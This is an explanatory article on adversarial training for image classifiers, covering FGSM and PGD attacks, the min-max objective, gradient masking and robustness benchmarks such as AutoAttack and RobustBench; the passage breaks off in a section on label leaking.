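# Adversarial training and the distributional explanations of the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy

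## Adversarial examples and the measurement of robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a program alters each example so that the current model does badly on it, and the model then learns from the altered version. The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that a model gets wrong even though the correct label has not changed. The alterations are usually too slight for a person to notice. Most of this research concerns image classifiers.

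Adversarial training has outlasted most rival defences, but it leaves a large gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images, but only 45.8% of the same images under their strongest attack. Researchers disagree about why this gap persists. Several explanations attribute it to the data rather than to the network or the training procedure.

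### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a long list of numbers, and returns one score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's parameters, or weights, to reduce a loss, which is a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6.

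Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply, and the attacker uses it to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

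Three datasets recur throughout the field. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet is far larger and harder, and its usual version has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker with a free hand could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. The definition therefore needs a limit. The perturbation set, Δ, contains every alteration δ that the attacker may add to an image x. Two kinds of set dominate the literature:

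- ℓ∞: no single number in the image may change by more than ε.
- ℓ2: the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), may not exceed ε.

The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, but may change all 3,072 numbers in the image at once. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, with each number rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change a single number by half its range, or change all of them equally, by a little over 2/255 each.

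The limit on the perturbation, ε, has to be small enough that the correct label still applies. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The accuracy was that high only because the attack used in testing was weak. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can tell those images apart.

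Norm-based sets also represent real attackers poorly. Someone disguising malware has to keep the program working but doesn't have to keep the change small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the sets are highly limited, but defends them because they are precise enough for principled work and because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A model that withstands small norm-bounded changes may still fail against realistic ones.

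### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 norm, that made the network give that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with networks for digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube frames.

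Random noise was much less harmful. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still misclassify a very slightly altered version of almost every image.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and tested the other network on them. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks had the same design, and both halves of the data came from the same distribution, which is one reason later researchers looked for an explanation in the data.

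*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first influential explanation, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.05, the shift is about 4.8, although no single input contributes more than 0.002. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the score by less than 0.1.

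The same reasoning gives an attack that needs only one gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. FGSM moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear model that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

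The success of FGSM kept the linear explanation popular, but direct measurements of deep networks count against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same linear piece of the network. It found that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic for linear models still holds, and a function can change slope many times while continuing to increase, but "too linear" is at best an incomplete explanation for deep networks.

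### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and two gaps

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Because the set includes "no change", robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Some papers report error rates instead. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), for example, uses "standard error" and "robust error", which are 100% minus the corresponding accuracy.

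The clean-adversarial gap is a model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy on the same test set. The robust generalisation gap is its robust accuracy on the training images minus its robust accuracy on the test images, under the same attack. Hypothetical figures for two models show how much the two gaps can differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, test images | 85% | 85% |
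| Robust accuracy, test images | 50% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 55% | 95% |
| Clean-adversarial gap | 35 points | 35 points |
| Robust generalisation gap | 5 points | 45 points |

Test scores alone do not distinguish Model A from Model B. Model A cannot withstand attacks even on its training images, while Model B withstands attacks on its training images but not on new ones. More training data is a natural remedy to try for Model B, but a much less obvious one for Model A.

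Real networks can resemble Model B. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of about 87% and a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, a clean-adversarial gap of about 40 points. Its robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on training images than on test images, which is its robust generalisation gap. On MNIST, the same method gave roughly 90% robust accuracy, with similar results on training and test images.

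### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Robust accuracy, as defined above, depends on every point in the perturbation set, and nobody can check them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that for norm-based sets the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Random sampling cannot replace an exact check. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion, whereas a competent attacker would find it directly.

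In practice, researchers measure robustness by running attacks and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, because a better attack might succeed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

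The looseness of the upper bound depends on the attack and on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box method in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the target. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against several of these attacks, all limited to changes of at most 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss, then projects the result back into the set of allowed perturbations.

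| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, but a defender who tested it only with the weakest transfer attack could have reported 86% robust accuracy. The drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD is also relevant to the linear explanation, because one FGSM step would do the most damage possible on a truly linear function, and here repeated steps did much more.

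Carlini and colleagues insist on white-box testing because they assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the system. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence, since an off-the-shelf attack may fail simply because its makers tuned it on older defences.

### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD and FGSM both use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and for some years it produced many impressive results that were later overturned.

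Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a formal proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. Some of these passed the image through a clean-up step with no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as normal but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. Other defences randomised the image or the network, which made the gradient from any one run misleading, so the attackers averaged over many runs to recover a usable direction. A third group ran a long optimisation loop before classifying, which made gradients vanish or explode. For these, the attackers rewrote the problem to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

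These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Some results are warning signs that an evaluation overstates robustness. A white-box attacker knows more than a black-box one, so if the black-box attack does better, something is preventing the stronger attack from getting useful gradients. The same is true if a one-step attack beats an iterative one. If an attack with no limit on ε still leaves some images correctly classified, the attack is broken, since unlimited changes can erase any image.

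Masking can also arise from the scale of a classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the correct label rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to 0, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network on which a cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while an attack with a loss that ignores scale lowered it to 41.16%.

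### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who carries them out. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning, and built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and going back to the best point so far.
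- The same procedure on a loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because an attack that works well on one network can fail almost entirely on another.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only 3 points from its reported 47.04%, which put it ahead of several later defences that had been reported as better.

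RobustBench uses this test for public leaderboards on CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, where the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Croce and colleagues rerun the evaluations themselves instead of relying on submitted numbers. They admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying, which excludes the constructions that had misled earlier evaluations. These restrictions also exclude sound defences of the same kinds, and Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if reliable tests for such defences appear.

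AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, then 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack thirty times. The gradient-free Square Attack had outperformed the gradient-based attacks by more than 10 points, which revealed the problem. AutoAttack now prints a warning when that margin exceeds 0.2 points. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model with any attack.

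*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists no ordinarily trained models for comparison. A clean-adversarial gap can shrink because robust accuracy rises or because clean accuracy falls, and the leaderboard alone does not show how much clean accuracy a robust model has lost. One architecture reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images after adversarial training and 95.2% after ordinary training.

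## The worst-case view: training on the most damaging perturbation

The worst-case view starts with the security question of what an attacker is allowed to do. The defender answers it by fixing a set of perturbations, then trains the network to keep its loss low on the most damaging one. If the loss is low there, it is low on every other perturbation in the set, so any attack that stays inside the set fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

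On this view, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy remains because nobody has yet solved the optimisation problem well enough. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness of their CIFAR-10 network "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks trained the same way to do better.

### From Wald's statistics to neural networks

The idea is much older than adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it from 1939 onwards. In Wald's problem, a statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. The statistician works out each rule's average loss in the state where that rule does worst, then picks the rule with the lowest such loss. Robust optimisation, a later branch of applied mathematics, treats uncertain data the same way. For example, an engineer who knows each measurement only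 to within some tolerance looks for the design that performs best when the measurements take their least favourable values.

Goodfellow and colleagues brought this reasoning to adversarial examples in 2014. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but their search for each example was too slow to repeat at scale. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples against the current network at every update. They used what is now known as hybrid adversarial training, which averages the loss on the clean image and the loss on the altered one:

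α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training with α = 0.5 cut the error rate on FGSM-altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave error rates of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the benefit came from the direction of the alterations, not their size. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

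Goodfellow and colleagues described their method as a game against an adversary, but half of their objective was still the loss on clean images. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) dropped that half and wrote the problem as choosing the network that minimises the maximum loss over perturbations, for a general loss and any norm. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 50.1% after ordinary training, 90.4% with the mixed objective and 96.3% with their own. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, accuracy was 73.4% with the mixed objective and 75.0% with theirs.

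Those figures are almost certainly too high, because every attack in the test relied on a single linear approximation of the network. Five years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 limit, and the best CIFAR-10 network they tested classified only 72.9% of images correctly under attack.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, arrived at nearly the same objective from robust optimisation. They alternated between changing the images to raise the loss and changing the weights to lower it, one step at a time, and expected this to double the training time. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 65% of 1,712 adversarial examples that had all fooled an ordinary network, and its clean accuracy rose from 90.79% to 91.36%. But this is a weak test, because they had built the adversarial examples against the ordinary network. The paper also reported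 the implausible 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

### The min-max formula

Mądry and colleagues kept the worst-case objective and attacked it with many steps instead of one. They wrote it as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image x + δ. The label y stays the same.
- The maximum over δ in Δ is the inner maximisation. It finds the most damaging allowed alteration for this image and these weights.
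- E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D. The average worst-case loss is the robust risk. Since nobody has D itself, training uses the average over a sample, which is the empirical robust risk.
- The minimum over θ is the outer minimisation. It looks for the weights with the lowest robust risk.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses a perturbation separately for each image, after seeing the weights. An attacker who can see the weights is called a white-box attacker. We can also describe this attacker as replacing the whole distribution D with a worse one. Ordinary training is the special case in which Δ contains only the zero perturbation.

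A low robust risk limits the share of images on which an attacker can fool the network. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true robust risk were 0.07, an attacker could fool the network on at most about a tenth of images. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss, which a weak attack during training or testing will underestimate.

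Cross-entropy is also an imperfect proxy for errors. Suppose one alteration gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and three other labels 0.20 each. The answer is still right, with a loss of 0.92. If another alteration gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55, the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first alteration, which causes no error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to the formula's zero-sum form, in which the attacker maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises. They point out that algorithms built on it have not produced enough robustness.

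### The linear case

For a linear classifier, simple algebra solves the inner maximisation exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right, and then grows with its confidence. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises as the margin falls, so the attacker maximises the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

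Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The worst choice is δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ), which takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin for each input and gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. This is enough to misclassify an image with a margin of 0.9, but an image with a margin of 1.0 remains correctly classified under every perturbation in the set.

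FGSM finds this worst case exactly. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the image is −y·w multiplied by a positive number, so its sign is −y · sign(w). Multiplying by ε gives the same δ as above. Extra steps would not increase the loss further, because the gradient's sign is the same at every point.

The size of the penalty depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attacker reduces the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + …), which follows from a general result by Huang and colleagues. For the same weights and ε = 0.5, the margin falls by only about 0.28.

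Because the worst case has a formula, the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation of the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)) over the training set, using the worst-case margin instead of the clean one. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

The result resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of |w₁| + |w₂| + … to the loss to keep weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that weight decay adds the same penalty however confident the classifier is, whereas the adversarial penalty is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, so it has little effect when the margin is large. Subtracting 0.96 from a margin of 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.48, but subtracting it from a margin of 5 raises the loss by only about 0.01. In deep networks, weight decay also overestimates what an attacker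 can do. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained successfully against FGSM at ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its own training images.

### The training loop

No such formula exists for deep networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, with colour values from 0 to 255. One round of training goes as follows:

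1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move every number in every image by a random amount between −8 and 8. This is the random start.
3. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image. Move each number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means resetting any number that has moved more than 8 from its original value to the nearest allowed value. An implementation also has to keep every number between 0 and 255.
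5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until PGD has taken seven steps.
6. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small distance against it.

The attack update in steps 3 and 4 is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Consider a colour value that was originally 120, and so may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down. FGSM cannot make this correction, because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

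The weight update in step 6 is

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

for a batch of N images and a learning rate η. The clean images never enter this update. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image in each round, because the image gets a new start the next time it comes up.

The method is slow because each PGD step needs its own gradient. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) timed it with ℓ2 attacks on two graphics processors. A CIFAR-10 network took 1.2 hours to train normally and 9.1 hours with seven-step PGD. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours. Training with one gradient step is much faster, but it can leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

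### What Danskin's theorem licenses

Step 6 treats the altered images as ordinary data. This looks suspicious because the worst alteration depends on the weights. When the weights change, the attacker would choose a different alteration, and the gradient in step 6 does not account for that.

Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, says when ignoring it is legitimate. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient changes continuously with θ and δ. If a single alteration δ* attains the maximum, then

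∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ between −1 and 1. The attacker's best choice is δ* = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed at δ* gives δ*, which is also θ. The two slopes agree because a small change in δ at the maximum has no first-order effect on the loss, so the change in δ* as θ varies doesn't contribute to the slope.

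Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a small patch. Both create kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up a negligible share of the space and that training will practically never land on one. Huang and colleagues had already proved a version of the result that holds almost everywhere, for functions that are differentiable at almost every point and whose maximum cannot change arbitrarily fast.

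A harder problem is that the theorem requires a global maximum, and PGD finds local ones. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore says that the theorem does not strictly apply, though it notes that the method works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly repair the argument by pointing out that any local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then makes progress against the perturbation that PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst one.

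When several alterations tie for the maximum, the theorem gives a weaker result. The worst-case loss then falls only if the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

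This failure can occur with just two weights. Suppose that alterations A and B of the same image are equally damaging, that the loss on A has gradient (1, 1), and that the loss on B has gradient (−2, 1). A step against A's gradient lowers both weights by t. The loss on A falls by 2t, but the loss on B rises by t, so the worst-case loss rises, however small t is. Lowering only the second weight by t would have reduced both losses.

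*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version of the theorem in its proofs, but this version does not support the claim either. It guarantees that the gradient at one maximiser is a subgradient, a generalised slope for functions with corners, but moving against a subgradient can increase a function. The convex version also does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

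Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method takes several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, training was more stable than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this.

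Alternating between attacker and learner may also never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied an idealised version in which each side makes its best possible reply to the other. They proved that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has exactly one equilibrium in fixed strategies and that equilibrium is robust. Real training changes the weights in small steps, so the proof does not apply to it directly. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental, though Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect it to work.

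### The loss landscape and the first-order adversary

The worst-case view would be of little use if PGD usually stopped at poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested whether it does by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set around each of a few test images. They did this on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, running each attack until the loss stopped rising.

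For a given image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The attacks reached different maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points in the set and in nearly perpendicular directions from one another. Many different perturbations were therefore about equally damaging to each image. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only first-order information, meaning gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other gradient-based attack. They compared this standard to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an attacker with unlimited power could. They conceded that the loss might have isolated,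 much higher maxima that gradient methods would rarely find.

The concentration of losses is good evidence that one run of PGD gives a fair estimate of the worst-case loss. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because an image counts as misclassified if even one attempt fools the network, and a small increase in loss can be enough when the network is nearly undecided. The same finding makes the counterexample by Latorre and colleagues more worrying. If it is normal for many distant perturbations to be almost equally damaging, training on one of them may do little to protect against the rest.

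### Capacity and the main results

Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes around them, which contain the perturbations allowed under an ℓ∞ limit. A boundary that avoids every box has to bend more, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a very small network. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version with layers ten times wider.

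| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 91.9 points |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% | 35.7 points |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% | 91.7 points |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 points |

PGD training cut the gap by more than half in both networks. Of the two PGD-trained networks, the wider one scored 7.9 points higher on clean accuracy but only 2.1 points higher on robust accuracy, so its gap was larger. This fits poorly with the view that the gap is mainly due to limited capacity, at least at these sizes. PGD training also lowered clean accuracy in both networks, though later methods such as TRADES let designers adjust the size of that drop.

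The MNIST results were far better. The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 93.2% under 40-step PGD with one start, and 90.4% with twenty starts. Under the strongest PGD attack, with 100 steps and twenty starts, it was 89.3%. An ordinarily trained version had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM, a much weaker attack.

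Thresholding explains part of the success on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that their trained network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold removes most changes of up to 0.3 without losing the digit. Colour photographs depend on intermediate values, and no comparable shortcut is available for them. But thresholds alone were not enough. When Mądry and colleagues added thresholds and the network's other observed strategies to a model by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the model on every test image.

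Worst-case training also changes what networks learn from photographs. For *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new linear classifier for each new task. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, but they reached 95.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for ordinary ones. They had the higher average accuracy on all twelve datasets, sometimes by a very small margin.

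### What later attacks did to the scores

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks. They published the training code but kept the weights secret for a few months, then released them for white-box attacks. The leaderboards of their *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) record how much further the submitted attacks lowered accuracy. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the same two networks.

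| Network | Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100-step PGD, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100-step PGD, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20-step PGD | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20-step PGD, 10 restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
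| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

The first-order conjecture held up well for these two networks. Almost four years of new attacks lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 1.6 points from its level under PGD with restarts. On CIFAR-10, restarting PGD accounted for more than half of the 3-point fall in accuracy.

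The conjecture did much worse as a general claim about networks. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 published models, all trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The most reliable version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy, and to 50.42% when it maximised the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score. Both attacks are first-order and take the same number of steps, so changing the loss alone lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points. A fixed step size also weakens PGD. The loss soon stops rising and further steps add little, so a large number of steps does not show that an attack was strong.

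The conjecture does not cover attacks without gradients, and on MNIST these were stronger. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the strongest gradient-based attack in AutoAttack lowered it to 90.57%. The network's first-layer thresholds may explain this, since a pixel well below the threshold has a gradient of zero.

The CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an adversarial accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, a gap of 43 points. Better attacks account for only 3 of those points, so the rest must come from the training procedure, the network or the data. On the same benchmark, an ordinarily trained network has an adversarial accuracy of 0.0%, and the best entry, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71%.

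## How the min-max training procedure fails in practice

Adversarial training can fail even on the training images, because it only approximates the inner maximisation. If the approximation is poor, a network can have a low training loss and still misclassify those images under PGD. Most such failures come from attempts to make the attack use less computation.

### What each attack step costs

Each PGD step requires one gradient computation, and the weight update requires one more. Training with a k-step attack therefore takes about k + 1 gradient computations per batch, or eight for seven-step PGD and two for FGSM, compared with one for ordinary training. Goodwin and colleagues measured similar ratios on CIFAR-10, where training took 7.4 times as long as ordinary training with seven steps and 2.3 times as long with one. Cutting the attack from seven steps to one saves about two thirds of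 the training time, which is why researchers kept trying single-step attacks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet using one-step attacks. They altered half the images in each training batch and left the rest clean. Their preferred attack takes one step towards the label with the lowest score, so it never uses the correct label. The table gives accuracies at ε = 16/255.

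| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the lowest-scoring label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the lowest-scoring label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training almost closed the gap for the attack used in training, and did next to nothing against iterative attacks.

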